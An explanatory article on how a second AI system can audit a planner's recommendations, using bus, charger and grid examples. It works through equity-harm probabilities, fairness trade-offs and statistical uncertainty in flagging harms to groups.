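# Using one AI system to audit the plans of another: equity harms and independent verification

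## What it means for one AI system to audit another's plan

Public agencies and utilities use software to help make decisions such as which streets a bus follows, where drivers can charge a car, and which parts of a power grid get batteries. A planner is an AI system that searches many options and recommends the one that scores best on a stated objective, such as average travel time. It may be a mathematical solver, a policy learned by trial and error, or an agent built on a large language model (an AI system trained to produce text). The plan with the best score can still leave one neighbourhood or income group worse off than before. In an AI audit, a second AI system, the auditor, estimates how likely such a harm is and reports the result to the people who have to decide. The hard part is determining whether that report counts as an independent check.

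### How a planner arrives at a plan

A planner needs a list of options, a formula that scores them, constraints that rule some of them out, and forecasts that supply numbers for the formula. *Building Fairer Futures* (Le and Espinoza, 2024), an advocacy report on AI in government, describes the techniques involved. Forecasting algorithms project future demand from past data. Clustering algorithms group areas that are similar in characteristics such as income or infrastructure. Optimisation algorithms then look for the option with the highest or lowest score within constraints such as a budget.

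Vehicle chargers are a typical case. EVI-Pro, one of the EVI-X tools, models future travel, energy demand and drivers' preferences to estimate how many charging stations a locality needs to meet its electric vehicle targets. Another EVI-X tool, EVI-Equity, suggests fairer ways to distribute them. Le and Espinoza want cities to involve residents in choosing the scenarios for such models, so that public money also reaches apartment blocks and workplaces. Presumably, they worry that if a forecast is based on the assumption that future electric cars will belong to the same sort of household as today's, the chargers will go to those households too.

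The number of possible layouts for power equipment grows quickly with the number of locations. *SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026), a method for finding ethically troubling test cases, used a simulated grid with 20 possible locations for small energy units, such as the solar inverters and batteries mentioned in a companion page, *How do you test if an autonomous system is ethical?* Each location either gets a unit or does not, so there are 2^20 layouts, a little over a million, before anyone sets the units' power limits. The researchers scored each layout on how even the voltage is across the network, what the layout costs, how well it serves rural and under-served points, and whether voltages stay above a safe level.

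A planner is useful here because nobody can go through a million layouts by hand. But who benefits depends largely on which of the four measures goes into the planner's objective. When Parashar and colleagues simulated a stakeholder who cared mainly about under-served areas, the best layout served those areas well but was expensive. The best layout for a simulated stakeholder who cared mainly about cost was cheap but served those areas badly. MIT News' *Evaluating the ethics of autonomous systems* raises the same worry with the example of a low-cost power plan that might leave poorer neighbourhoods more exposed to outages than richer ones.

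Something similar happened in California in 2022, when the state's utilities regulator planned to use a model from the firm CostQuest to guide $2 billion in broadband grants. The model chose priority locations by forecasting demand and financial viability. Le and Espinoza say this favoured wealthier areas because they were more profitable to serve. After community groups objected, the regulator replaced the model with CalEnviroScreen, a state tool that ranks neighbourhoods by pollution and social vulnerability. Le and Espinoza side with the objectors but concede that the substitute was awkward, since pollution does not necessarily track the need for broadband. They think the regulator could have kept the model and rewritten its objective, which is what they complain about; they do not claim that the software miscalculated anything.

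### Two bus plans

An invented example illustrates the conflict. A city has 80,000 people in district A and 20,000 in the poorer district B. Its planner is choosing between two redesigns of the bus network and aims to maximize the average number of minutes saved per trip, compared with today's buses. For simplicity, everyone makes the same number of trips.

| | District A (80,000 people) | District B (20,000 people) | City average |
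|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | saves 4 minutes | loses 3 minutes | saves 2.6 minutes |
| Plan 2 | saves 2.5 minutes | saves 2 minutes | saves 2.4 minutes |

District A holds 80% of the population, so Plan 1 averages (0.8 × 4) − (0.2 × 3) = 2.6 minutes and Plan 2 averages (0.8 × 2.5) + (0.2 × 2) = 2.4. The planner recommends Plan 1.

Plan 1 does score better on the planner's own terms, but only by 0.2 minutes, or twelve seconds, a trip. Choosing it over Plan 2 means that residents of district B lose three minutes instead of saving two. A small change in how the city weights residents' time would also change the ranking. If a minute of a B resident's time counted as 1.2 minutes of an A resident's, the two plans would tie, and at any higher weight Plan 2 would win. A constraint that no district may lose time would have ruled out Plan 1 before scoring. Nobody had given the planner either the weight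 or the constraint.

### From plan to flag

In the bus case, the auditor starts with Plan 1, today's timetable, and the data behind the forecast (where people live, which trips they make and how long those trips take). Ideally the city also hands over Plan 2 and the other options the planner rejected. Without them, the auditor can report that district B loses three minutes, but not that the city could have avoided this in exchange for twelve seconds a trip.

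The auditor then predicts the outcome for each group separately. This step contributes most to the audit, though the planner's objective doesn't require it. The 2.6-minute figure already includes District B's loss, but no one could detect that loss from the figure alone.

The next step is a comparison, for which the city must already have chosen a threshold and a baseline. An equity harm is a loss that a plan imposes on an identifiable group, beyond that threshold and relative to that baseline. Both choices can change the result. Under Plan 1, trips in district B take three minutes longer than on today's buses and five minutes longer than under Plan 2. With a four-minute threshold, Plan 1 would therefore count as a harm only if the baseline were Plan 2, even though the predictions are the same in both cases.

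Because the travel times are forecasts, the auditor reports a probability of harm, which requires a separate calculation. If that probability exceeds a level the city fixed in advance, the auditor issues a flag. For the flag to be useful, the auditor must explain which group loses, by how much and against what baseline, and which feature of the plan is responsible, such as the closure of a cross-town line. Without these details, an official given only a probability such as 0.7 would have little to investigate. The city still decides whether to replace Plan 1 with Plan 2.

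Human auditors have long had names for these stages. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2026) defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for obtaining objective evidence and judging how far it meets the audit criteria. A finding is the result of comparing the evidence with the criteria. In the bus case, the threshold and baseline are the criteria, the travel data are the evidence, and the flag is a finding.

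ISO's auditing terms only loosely fit an AI system that audits plans. ISO defines an auditor as a person, so calling software an auditor extends the term. ISO also calls for audit evidence to be verifiable, but an auditor of plans works largely with predictions, which nobody can confirm until the plan is carried out.

### Computed correctly, predicted correctly, acceptable

Someone who asks whether Plan 1 is all right could mean several different things, and each calls for its own kind of evidence.

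She might be asking whether the planner computed the plan correctly. Anyone can redo the sums and see that 2.6 is more than 2.4. It is harder to show that the planner did not overlook a third plan with a better average, but that is also a calculation.

Or she might want to know whether the plan will have the predicted effects. That depends on traffic, how reliably the buses run and whether passengers change their habits, so redoing the sums won't help. The relevant evidence is how accurate similar forecasts have been and, once the new routes open, what happens to travel times.

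She might also be asking whether it is acceptable for 80,000 people to save four minutes a trip if 20,000 poorer people each lose three. Better travel data will not answer that question. Someone with the authority to set a standard has to do so. Even if the auditor takes its standard from a language model instructed to judge fairness, someone has still set that standard, and it is important to know who.

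An older distinction from software engineering partly applies here. A standard from IEEE, the engineering association, separates checking whether a product conforms to its requirements from checking whether it satisfies its intended use. Florence, in slides on software testing, gives the popular version, which is that verification ensures "you built it right" and validation ensures "you built the right thing". If the city asked for a lower average travel time, and wanted the network only for that purpose, Plan 1 passes both checks. District B matters to these checks only if someone wrote it into the requirements. The California model could also have passed both checks as a tool for finding profitable places to lay cable, and the objections to it would still have stood.

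So success on one question does not imply success on the next. An auditor that reruns the planner's own forecast and also gets 2.6 has confirmed the arithmetic but has not tested whether the forecast is good.

### Verification, evaluation and audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is about outside scrutiny of the companies that build the most advanced AI models, but its terms apply well enough to bus routes. It defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses a system or the organisation that runs it. An audit, which can include both, is a systematic, evidence-based examination by a qualified party, meant to assure others that stated information is accurate or that the thing examined meets the applicable standards.

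Checking the statement "Plan 1 saves 2.6 minutes on average" is therefore verification, and estimating how Plan 1 changes travel times in district B is evaluation. An audit compares the results with the city's threshold and reports on them to somebody who will rely on the report. This sense of verification is wider than Florence's because it covers any specific claim, not only conformity with requirements. "Plan 1 is fair" is too vague to verify, but an auditor could verify "No district loses more than two minutes a trip compared with today's timetable", at least once the buses are running.

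Audits also differ in who conducts them, though sources define the categories differently. ISO calls an audit first-party if the organisation conducts it on itself or has someone do so on its behalf. Parties with an interest in the organisation, such as its customers, conduct second-party audits, and independent auditing organisations, including certification bodies and government agencies, conduct third-party audits. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of people and organisations involved in auditing AI, instead defines first-party auditors as internal teams, second-party auditors as contractors, and third-party auditors as those with no contractual relationship with the target.

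If the bus agency hires a consultancy to audit its planner, the audit is first-party under ISO's scheme, because the consultancy acts on the agency's behalf, but second-party under the survey's. People dispute these labels in practice. The hiring-software company pymetrics paid for an audit of its product, and some of its employees co-wrote the resulting study. When the company marketed the study as a "third-party audit", many researchers in the field objected in an open letter. By contrast, journalists at ProPublica had no ties to the firm Northpointe when they analysed its scores for predicting reoffending. They found that the scores wrongly marked Black defendants as likely reoffenders more often than white defendants.

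Whether an audit is internal or external depends on who runs it, not on the software. The same auditor, with the same settings, could serve the bus agency, a residents' association in district B or a national regulator. The distinction still affects how people receive the audit. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, report that outsiders tend not to regard internal audits as credible or independent, partly because organisations rarely share the results.

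### Why a second machine, and what independence adds

The case for using a machine rests on volume, speed and cost. Human experts are expensive and can make only so many comparisons. Parashar told MIT News that they tire and become inconsistent after hundreds or thousands of cases. In *AI auditing AI*, an opinion piece with no data of its own, Shark adds that software can check outputs as they appear, but warns that running two systems side by side can be expensive.

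Independence is a separate matter, and people defined it with organisations in mind. The European Union Agency for Railways' glossary entry *Audit* requires that auditors have no responsibility for what they audit. Florence goes further and says the checking organisation should be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. Brundage and colleagues expect an outside auditor to bring a fresh view, which guards against groupthink, and distance from the commercial pressure to declare a product ready. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, likewise hopes outside assessment will complement internal checks with independence of method and extra expertise.

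With an AI auditor, it is easier to avoid a financial stake in the plan than to get a fresh view of it. Software has no bonus that depends on Plan 1. The people who configure and run it might, but a city can choose someone else to run it. However, Shark points out that two models trained on similar data may share blind spots. Shared inputs can cause the same problem. If the city's trip records miss many of the journeys that start in district B, a planner and an auditor that both rely on those records will miss them too, whoever owns the auditor.

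## How the probability of harm to a group is calculated

To estimate how likely a plan is to harm a group, the auditor runs the plan through many simulated futures and counts how often the group's loss crosses the threshold. If district B's loss crosses it in 310 futures out of 1,000, the estimated probability of harm is 31%. Most of what people could dispute is decided before the simulations run, when someone chooses the group, the outcome, the baseline, the threshold and how widely the futures should vary.

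### What the city has to choose first

District B is a convenient group because most transport data describe areas. The National Academies' *A Review of Current Practice, Data, and Metrics* (2025), which covers how American transport agencies measure equity, reports that place-based measures are the most common but miss differences among the people who live in a place. For example, a census tract (a small area used for US census statistics) may have good access to jobs by car while its residents without cars have poor access.

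The same thing could happen in the bus example. District B's average loss of three minutes might mean that all 20,000 residents lose three minutes, or that 5,000 people who rely on the cross-town line lose 15 minutes each while the other 15,000 gain one. With a five-minute threshold, an auditor that treats the cross-town passengers as a separate group will find a large harm, while one that looks only at the district average may find none.

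The travel model determines whether the auditor can separate out those passengers. Most American regional planning agencies that have such a model use a trip-based one, which predicts travel between zones and cannot follow individuals. An activity-based model simulates each person's trips and includes their income and other characteristics, so the auditor could pick out groups such as low-income residents without cars. The National Academies note that activity-based models cost more and are more complex, so generally only the largest agencies run them.

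The choice of outcome also matters. Travel models readily produce minutes per trip, but people mostly care about reaching jobs, clinics and shops, and average travel time is a fairly weak guide to that. It also leaves out trips that people would like to make but don't. If Plan 1 closes the cross-town line and some passengers give up their longest journeys, those journeys drop out of the average and B's measured loss gets smaller.

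Today's timetable, run through the same simulated futures as Plan 1, is a better baseline than this year's journey times. The auditor can then compare the two networks within each future. Traffic may get slower over the next five years whatever the city does. If the auditor compared Plan 1 in five years' time with this year's journey times, it would attribute to the plan delays that congestion would have caused on the old network too.

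As for the threshold, the National Academies describe two common ideas of an equitable outcome. The egalitarian view concerns how groups compare with each other, while the sufficientarian view concerns whether everyone reaches an adequate level, such as good health care within 45 minutes of home. They point out that equality alone doesn't guarantee good conditions, since everyone can have equally bad air. A rule that no district may lose more than five minutes doesn't quite fit either view, because it only limits how much a plan may change things. If residents of district B already need 70 minutes to reach a hospital, a plan that leaves that time unchanged passes.

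### The bus example

Each simulated future is a set of guesses about unknowns such as how fast traffic will grow, how reliably the buses will run and how many passengers will change their route. The travel model uses each set to calculate journey times under today's timetable and under the plan. B's loss in that future is the journey time under the plan minus the journey time under today's timetable.

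Suppose that district B's loss under Plan 1, across all the futures, follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 3 minutes and a standard deviation of 4. In about two-thirds of futures, the result is between a gain of 1 minute and a loss of 7. The city has set the threshold for harm at 5 minutes, which is (5 − 3) / 4 = 0.5 standard deviations above the mean. About 31% of a normal distribution lies above that point, so Plan 1 has about a 31% chance of harming district B. An auditor that only compared the expected loss with the threshold would have passed the plan, because 3 minutes is less than 5.

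Under Plan 2, B's mean loss is −2 minutes, a gain of two minutes. With the same standard deviation, the threshold is (5 + 2) / 4 = 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the probability of harm is about 4%.

These figures depend heavily on the threshold:

| Threshold | Probability of harm to B, Plan 1 | Probability of harm to B, Plan 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 50% | 11% |
| 5 minutes | 31% | 4% |
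| 8 minutes | 11% | 0.6% |

If the city has told the auditor to issue a flag whenever the probability exceeds 25%, the auditor flags Plan 1 at a threshold of three or five minutes but not at eight, even though the forecast is the same. The choice of threshold therefore matters to an official deciding whether Plan 1 is safe enough. It doesn't affect which plan is safer for district B, because Plan 1 is riskier for B than Plan 2 at every threshold in the table.

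When the baseline is another plan instead of today's network, the probability of harm also depends on whether the auditor simulates both plans under the same conditions. Suppose Plan 1 makes journeys in district B five minutes longer on average than Plan 2 does, and the threshold for harm is four minutes. If traffic and weather would shift journey times equally under both plans, B is five minutes worse off in every future, and the probability of harm is 100%. But if the auditor simulates each plan separately, with unrelated traffic and weather, the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 5.7 minutes, and the probability falls to 57%. It falls only because the auditor is comparing the plans under different conditions, such as Plan 1 on a rainy day and Plan 2 on a dry one.

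Ideally, the standard deviation of 4 would come from a record of how far off earlier forecasts for similar districts were. Such records seem to be rare. The National Academies found no examples of state transport departments or regional planning agencies that had evaluated the equity of outcomes after finishing a project. Without a record, the standard deviation is partly a guess. A standard deviation of 2 would give Plan 1 a 16% probability of harm, and a standard deviation of 8 would give it 40%. Running more futures reduces the sampling error in the count, but it doesn't correct a wrong standard deviation.

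### What an average hides

The auditor can summarise the same set of futures in several ways. The expected loss is the average loss over all of them. The probability of harm is the share of futures in which the loss crosses the threshold. The auditor can also average the loss over only the worst futures, such as the worst tenth, a measure known in finance as expected shortfall.

Two more hypothetical plans show how these can differ. Under the "steady" plan, B's loss again has a mean of 3 minutes, but the standard deviation is only 1 minute. Under the "bridge" plan, all of B's buses cross one old bridge. In 95% of futures the bridge stays open and residents lose 1 minute a trip, and in the other 5% it closes and they lose 41 minutes.

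| Plan | Expected loss for B | Probability of a loss above 5 minutes | Average loss in the worst tenth of futures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | 3 minutes | 31% | 10 minutes |
| Plan 2 | −2 minutes | 4% | 5 minutes |
| Steady plan | 3 minutes | 2% | 4.8 minutes |
| Bridge plan | 3 minutes | 5% | 21 minutes |

The expected loss is the same for Plan 1, the steady plan and the bridge plan, though hardly anyone in district B would be indifferent between them. The probability of harm distinguishes Plan 1 from the steady plan, but it makes the bridge plan look about as safe as Plan 2, because losses of six minutes and 41 minutes each count as one crossing of the threshold. Only the average over the worst cases shows how large the bridge plan's losses can be.

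That average also has a weakness, because it depends entirely on the rare futures, for which the auditor has the least data. If the chance of the bridge closing is really 1% rather than 5%, the figure of 21 minutes falls to 5. So it makes sense for the auditor to report all three summaries, since they come from the same simulation and the extra work is negligible.

### The price of fairness

The city will also want to know what it gives up by choosing Plan 2. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011), in *The Price of Fairness*, define a measure for this. Take the highest total benefit that any allocation can achieve, subtract the total under the fair allocation, and divide by the highest total:

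price of fairness = (best total − fair total) / best total

With the average savings from the bus example, this is (2.6 − 2.4) / 2.6, or about 8%.

Someone must first decide what counts as fair. Bertsimas and colleagues study two standards. Max-min fairness makes the worst-off party as well off as possible. Plan 2 is the fair choice by that standard because the worse-off district saves two minutes under it and loses three under Plan 1. Proportional fairness permits shifting resources from one party to another if the gainer's benefit rises by a larger percentage than the loser's falls.

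Bertsimas and colleagues use air traffic as their motivating case. Delays were adding an estimated $10 billion a year to American airlines' direct operating costs, and researchers had worked out how to schedule flights to minimize the cost of delays to the industry as a whole. But most of these proposals went unused. Bertsimas and colleagues attribute this to fairness, because some airlines might have ended up worse off than before.

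The bus example doesn't strictly fit their definition, which assumes that nobody's benefit is negative, because district B loses three minutes under Plan 1. One fix is to measure savings against an imaginary network where each trip takes three minutes longer than today. Plan 1 then saves A seven minutes and B none, for an average of 5.6, and Plan 2 averages 5.4. The price of fairness is now 0.2 / 5.6, or under 4%. The plans are the same and the city still gives up twelve seconds a trip, but moving the zero point has halved the percentage. An auditor should therefore always give the price of fairness in minutes as well.

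The figure also leaves out the five minutes per trip that district B gains in exchange for the twelve seconds.

Bertsimas and colleagues prove upper limits on the price of fairness that depend only on the number of parties. The limits apply when, roughly speaking, the set of achievable outcomes has no gaps, so the planner can aim for any mixture of two outcomes. Otherwise, the price can be arbitrarily large. A choice between two fixed bus networks doesn't meet this condition, so the city would have to calculate the price for its own plans.

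### One clinic, two districts and a coin

Suppose a city can afford only one new clinic, two districts need it equally, and the city tosses a coin to choose between them. Each district has a 50% chance of getting the clinic, so the procedure is fair ex ante (in what each can expect before the toss). But the result is unfair ex post (in what each receives), because only one district gets a clinic.

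An auditor that checks each group's probability of harm separately can miss a harm that is certain to occur. Suppose a plan will leave one of two districts without a clinic, with a 50% probability for each. If the auditor counts this as an equity harm but flags only probabilities above 60%, it will flag neither district, even though one is certain to be harmed. The auditor should therefore report the probability that at least one group is harmed, alongside the probability for each group.

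Some ex post unfairness is unavoidable when the city has only one clinic to place. It can do much better with ten, but a coin toss that gives all ten to one district is still perfectly fair ex ante. Freeman, Shah and Vaish (2020), in *Best of Both Worlds*, designed an algorithm that rules out such one-sided outcomes. It chooses at random only among allocations that are nearly fair, where any party's envy of another would end if the other lost a single item. It also sets the odds so that nobody envies anyone else's prospects. They prove that a lottery cannot always meet both conditions and also be efficient, meaning that no other allocation would improve one party's prospects without worsening another's.

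Manshadi, Niazadeh and Rodilitz (2021), in *Fair Dynamic Rationing*, put the distinction into formulas. They studied how an agency should ration supplies when requests arrive one after another, as happened in spring 2020 when American states asked the Federal Emergency Management Agency for medical equipment. A state's fill rate is the fraction of its need that the agency meets. The two measures take the same ingredients in a different order:

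- ex ante: work out each state's expected fill rate, then take the lowest;
- ex post: find the lowest fill rate in each possible future, then take the average.

For the clinic, the ex ante score is 1/2 and the ex post score is 0.

The paper gives a small example with two states. Three futures are equally likely: neither state needs anything, only the first needs one unit, or both need one unit. The agency has one unit to divide. When the first state asks, the agency must decide how much to give it. The ex post score is 2/3 whether the first state gets half the unit, two-thirds or all of it, but the ex ante scores differ. If the first state gets half, its expected fill rate is 67% and the second's is 83%. If it gets everything, the second state's expected rate is 67%. If it gets two-thirds, both states have an expected rate of 78%.

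The rule proposed by Manshadi and colleagues would also give it two-thirds. The rule splits the remaining stock in proportion to the present request and the expected later ones, and they prove that no other rule offers a better guarantee on either measure. In general, as the example illustrates, the ex post score is never higher than the ex ante score, and when the two are equal, the same party is worst off in every future.

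Manshadi and colleagues care more about the ex post measure, because states live through only one version of a pandemic, and a policy with a good ex ante score can be unfair in every version. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (Barak and Talgam-Cohen, 2026) makes a case for the ex ante measure. It studies where to put a facility when people want to travel as little as possible to reach it. Suppose two people live two miles apart. If a coin toss places the facility at one person's home, one of them travels two miles and the other none, so each expects to travel one mile. If the facility goes at the midpoint, each travels one mile for certain. The ex ante measure takes each person's expected distance and then the larger of the two, which is one mile either way, so it rates the two options equally. The ex post measure takes the longer distance in each outcome and then averages over outcomes, which gives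 two miles for the coin toss and one for the midpoint.

A resident can manipulate the midpoint by claiming to live farther out than she does, which pulls the facility towards her. Along a line, tossing a coin between the two outermost reported addresses removes that incentive and does as well as the ideal location on the ex ante measure. On the ex post measure, no cheat-proof method can guarantee a value below 1.5 times the ideal. Barak and Talgam-Cohen also show that the ex ante advantage disappears when locations have many dimensions.

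So the disagreement depends partly on whether people can lie about their needs. Manshadi and colleagues assume that they can't, since the government can verify a state's demand in an emergency. A bus redesign looks more like their case, because the travel data come mostly from records, not from claims that residents could inflate. The city also carries out the redesign only once, so District B would get little comfort from hearing that it had good prospects before the decision.

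### Groups with thin data

A probability can be accurate on average for a group and still be nearly useless for telling its members apart. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (Rastogi and Joachims, 2024) gives the example of a college with 500 places and 12,000 applicants. The college has plenty of data on the 10,000 applicants in the majority group, and its model gives 1,000 of them a 90% chance of being qualified and the other 9,000 a 1% chance. The college has much less data on the 2,000 minority applicants, so the model gives each of them a 10% chance.

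These predictions are well calibrated, which means that about 10% of applicants with a 10% score are qualified. But if the staff read applications in order of score, they will fill all 500 places from the about 900 qualified people at the top of the majority list before they open any minority applications. None of the about 200 qualified people in the minority group will get a place.

The same thing can happen with flags. Suppose the auditor is well calibrated in both districts and its flag level is 50%. District B has 20 neighbourhoods with few travel records, and the auditor gives each of them a 30% probability of harm. About six of them will suffer the harm, but none gets a flag. In district A, where the records are good, the probabilities are close to 0% or 100%, so the auditor flags most of the neighbourhoods that are really in danger.

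Sparse data make the estimated loss more uncertain, which can raise or lower the probability of harm. If the expected loss is three minutes and the threshold is five, more uncertainty raises the probability, as the bus example showed. If the expected loss is seven minutes, more uncertainty lowers it. The probability is 98% with a standard deviation of 1 minute and 60% with a standard deviation of 8 minutes. A city that flags plans above 75% would then flag the harm to a well-surveyed district but miss the same expected loss in a poorly surveyed one.

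Rastogi and Joachims propose choosing cases for human review so that each group gets the same fraction of its expected qualified members considered. In the bus example, officials would review some of B's 30% neighbourhoods before finishing all of A's high-scoring ones. This is somewhat less efficient. In another of their examples, with four places in a medical trial, ranking by probability alone finds 3.3 eligible people on average, and their method finds 3.0. But the reviews also produce new data about the group that lacked data.

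Unequal data are common in transport. Surveys often report results for larger areas in the countryside than in cities. The National Academies describe a worse case. In 2020, American Indian and Alaska Native people had the highest rate of deaths in vehicle crashes of any racial or ethnic group in the United States, nearly twice the overall rate. Yet a 2017 federal report had found the safety data for tribal areas so poor that the problems were hard to understand.

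### The objection that metrics hide moral choices

Karner, Pereira and Farber (2025), in *Advances and pitfalls in measuring transportation equity*, argue that the theory behind two popular families of equity measures is inconsistent with the egalitarian and sufficientarian concerns that matter in transport justice. One family uses the Gini coefficient, which summarizes inequality across a whole population in a single number. The other is used to identify "transit deserts", where people need more public transport than they have. They support their argument with an analysis of service cuts in Washington, D.C. during the pandemic in 2020.

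The Gini coefficient would stay the same if rich and poor residents swapped journey times, although most people who worry about transport equity would care a great deal about the swap. Rafe and Das (2026), in *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, summarise the wider complaint in this literature that equity metrics can leave out morally relevant baselines and hide the value judgements behind them.

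The complaint has some support in official tools. In June 2024, the National Academies looked up a census tract in Arizona, which includes land of the Pascua Yaqui Tribe, in two federal mapping tools. The White House's Climate and Economic Justice Screening Tool classified the tract as disadvantaged, but the Department of Transportation's tool did not. The tract's boundaries differed slightly between the tools because they used different censuses. The tools also relied on different data and cut-offs, and the National Academies warn that the choice of cut-off may be arbitrary. A resident who saw only one of the maps would have had no reason to suspect that her neighbourhood's classification depended on a value judgement.

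The probability of harm also depends on value judgements, but people can at least dispute a threshold once someone has stated it. A resident of district B who thinks five minutes is too lenient can ask for three, and the auditor can tell her that the probability of harm is then 50%. She can't challenge a planner that maximises the average in the same way, because nobody has stated what loss to her district would be too large. Many scholars in the field want more explicit standards rather than fewer numbers. Soukhov, Tiznado-Aitken and colleagues (2025) call for standards based on an explicit conception of justice, and for researchers to judge policies against explicit fairness criteria.

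This reply only works if the city publishes all of its choices. A debate about three minutes or five could easily distract everyone from the decision to treat district B as a single group, which may matter more. The auditor should also report more than a flag. When Rafe and Das sorted AI systems for transport into approval tiers, 75% of the assignments flipped after they changed the weights in their risk index. They recommend reporting a continuous score and how sensitive it is. For the bus plans, the table of probabilities at three thresholds serves much the same purpose.

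It also matters who can insist on a threshold. In the United States, some of the pressure came from federal rules on disparate impact, which occurs when a policy harms a protected group more than others without a legitimate reason, regardless of intent. According to the advocacy group Public Advocates, these rules underpinned the requirement that transit agencies analyse major service changes and fare changes for such effects. However, Planetizen's *How to Measure Transit Equity* (2023) describes a study with a test case in Santa Cruz, California, which found that the traditional measures under these rules did not correlate well with other measures of inequity. In June 2026 the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) removed disparate-impact liability from its regulations, partly to reduce compliance costs. An American city can still limit what district B may lose, but it now has less federal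 law to justify that limit.

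## How much evidence stands behind a flag

An auditor that finds harm to district B in 310 of 1,000 simulated futures can be wrong for two reasons. The futures it drew may be unrepresentative, which is simulation error, or the travel model used to simulate all of them may be wrong, which is model error.

### Simulation error and model error

If a fraction p of n independent simulated futures shows harm, the 95% margin of simulation error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.31 and n = 1,000, that is about 3 percentage points. With unlimited runs of the model, the share showing harm would probably settle between 28% and 34%. The city flags anything above 25%, so chance variation in the simulation is unlikely to explain this flag.

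The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of futures, so cutting it from 3 points to 1 takes about 8,200 futures. Rare harms need more futures; for example, if a bridge has a 1% chance of closing, 1,000 futures will include only about ten closures, and an estimate of 1% will have a margin of 0.6 points.

None of this tests the travel model. An error in the average loss matters just as much as the error in the standard deviation that we calculated earlier. If B's true average loss is four minutes instead of three, the probability of harm is 40%. If it is two minutes, the probability is 23% and the auditor should not have issued a flag. Even with a million futures, the auditor could report 31% with a margin of a tenth of a percentage point when the true probability is below the flag level.

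If the auditor runs several plausible travel models and averages their results, it can miss a harm. Suppose two models are equally credible. In one, B's passengers switch to a new express route and save three minutes. In the other, they can't reach the express stops and lose nine. The average is a three-minute loss, which is under the five-minute threshold, but there is a 50% chance that they lose nine minutes. Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019) warn more generally in *Bayesian Fairness* that a decision-maker who treats the averaged model as the truth may be very unfair under other models that are also quite likely. They propose measuring unfairness under each model separately, then weighting the results by how probable each model is.

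They also show why a city shouldn't insist on perfect fairness under every model. Even when each model alone allows a useful fair rule, sometimes the only rule that is perfectly fair under all of them is a trivial one that ignores all information about the people concerned. For buses, the equivalent might be never changing a route because some model always predicts harm to somebody.

### What a sample of passengers can show

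In a pilot, the auditor can compare real passengers. Suppose the city tries Plan 1 for a month and surveys 200 passengers from district A and 50 from district B. In A, 40 passengers (20%) lose more than five minutes a trip, and in B, 15 (30%) do. The measured gap is 10 percentage points, but a survey of another 250 passengers would probably have given a different figure.

A 95% confidence interval is a range produced by a method that captures the true value in 95% of samples. Here it runs from about −4 to 24 points, so B may be doing slightly better than A. If the city surveyed four times as many people and found the same percentages, the interval would narrow to between 3 and 17 points.

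The Bayesian alternative starts with a prior, which describes what the auditor believed before the survey. The survey data update it into a posterior, which gives a probability for each possible size of gap. If every rate of harm seemed equally likely beforehand, this survey gives a probability of more than 90% that B fares worse than A, and a little under 80% that the gap exceeds five points. Officials may find this easier to use because it answers their question directly. But they have to accept the prior, which has little effect on the result with 50 passengers but a large one with five. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) prefers confidence intervals, arguing that Bayesian models don't support the same kind of statistical analysis and ethical evaluation.

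Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty in Fairness Assessment*, argue for using posteriors. They studied classifiers, programs that sort people into categories such as good and bad credit risks. For each group, they counted the classifier's correct and incorrect decisions of each type, simulated many other sets of counts compatible with the data, and calculated accuracy and fairness for each set.

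In one comparison on credit data, the first classifier was 71% accurate and the second 61%, and their fairness gaps were 0.11 and 0.15. (The gap is the difference between groups in how often the classifier recognises people who belong in the positive category.) The first classifier scored better on both measures, but the posterior probability that it was actually better on both was only 14%, against 32% for the second. Barrainkua and colleagues also split the same data into training and test portions in 10,000 different ways, and the fairness results varied more than the accuracy results.

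*What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) cites this work as evidence that fairness conclusions can flip under ordinary sampling fluctuation. That is true of the credit example, but the conclusion that flipped there was a ranking of two classifiers on accuracy and fairness together. In another comparison, on income data, the fairness ranking held up with a probability of about 99%, and only the accuracy ranking was in doubt. A city choosing between Plan 1 and Plan 2 on both average time saved and harm to district B is making the same kind of joint comparison, so it should ask for the probability that one plan is better on both.

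### Forty neighbourhoods

Suppose the auditor tests 40 neighbourhoods separately, each at the 5% level, and the plan harms none of them. Each test has a 95% chance of producing no false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms in all 40 is 0.95^40, or about 13%. So there is an 87% chance of at least one false alarm, and on average there will be two.

The traditional remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. A neighbourhood is then flagged only if its result is significant at the 0.125% level, which keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5% but makes real harms harder to detect. The correction is also stricter than necessary when groups overlap. Low-income residents, residents without cars and low-income residents without cars are largely the same people, but the correction treats them as three unrelated groups.

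Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, get around this with the bootstrap, a method that measures uncertainty by resampling the data. They start with records that the classifier's developers didn't use for training, each with a decision and the true outcome. If there are 1,000 records, the auditor draws 1,000 at random, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then calculates how far each group's result has moved from its value in the original data, adjusts for group size, and keeps only the largest movement. It repeats this several hundred times to build a list of these largest movements.

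The auditor uses the 95th percentile of that list to set the margin for every group. In 95% of the resamples, that margin was wide enough for the worst group, and so for all the others. Overlapping groups move together in the resamples, so they widen the margin less than separate groups would. The auditor adjusts for size because small groups fluctuate so much that the margins for all but the largest groups would otherwise be too wide to use.

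Cherian and Candès use this guarantee to certify that a group is doing acceptably. They accept a weaker guarantee for flags because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false certificate. For flags, they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are wrong. The auditor calculates a p-value for each group (the probability of a result at least as bad as the observed one if there were no excessive gap) and sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. With 40 groups and a 10% limit, it compares the smallest with 0.25%, the next with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. It then flags every group up to the last one whose p-value is at or below its threshold.

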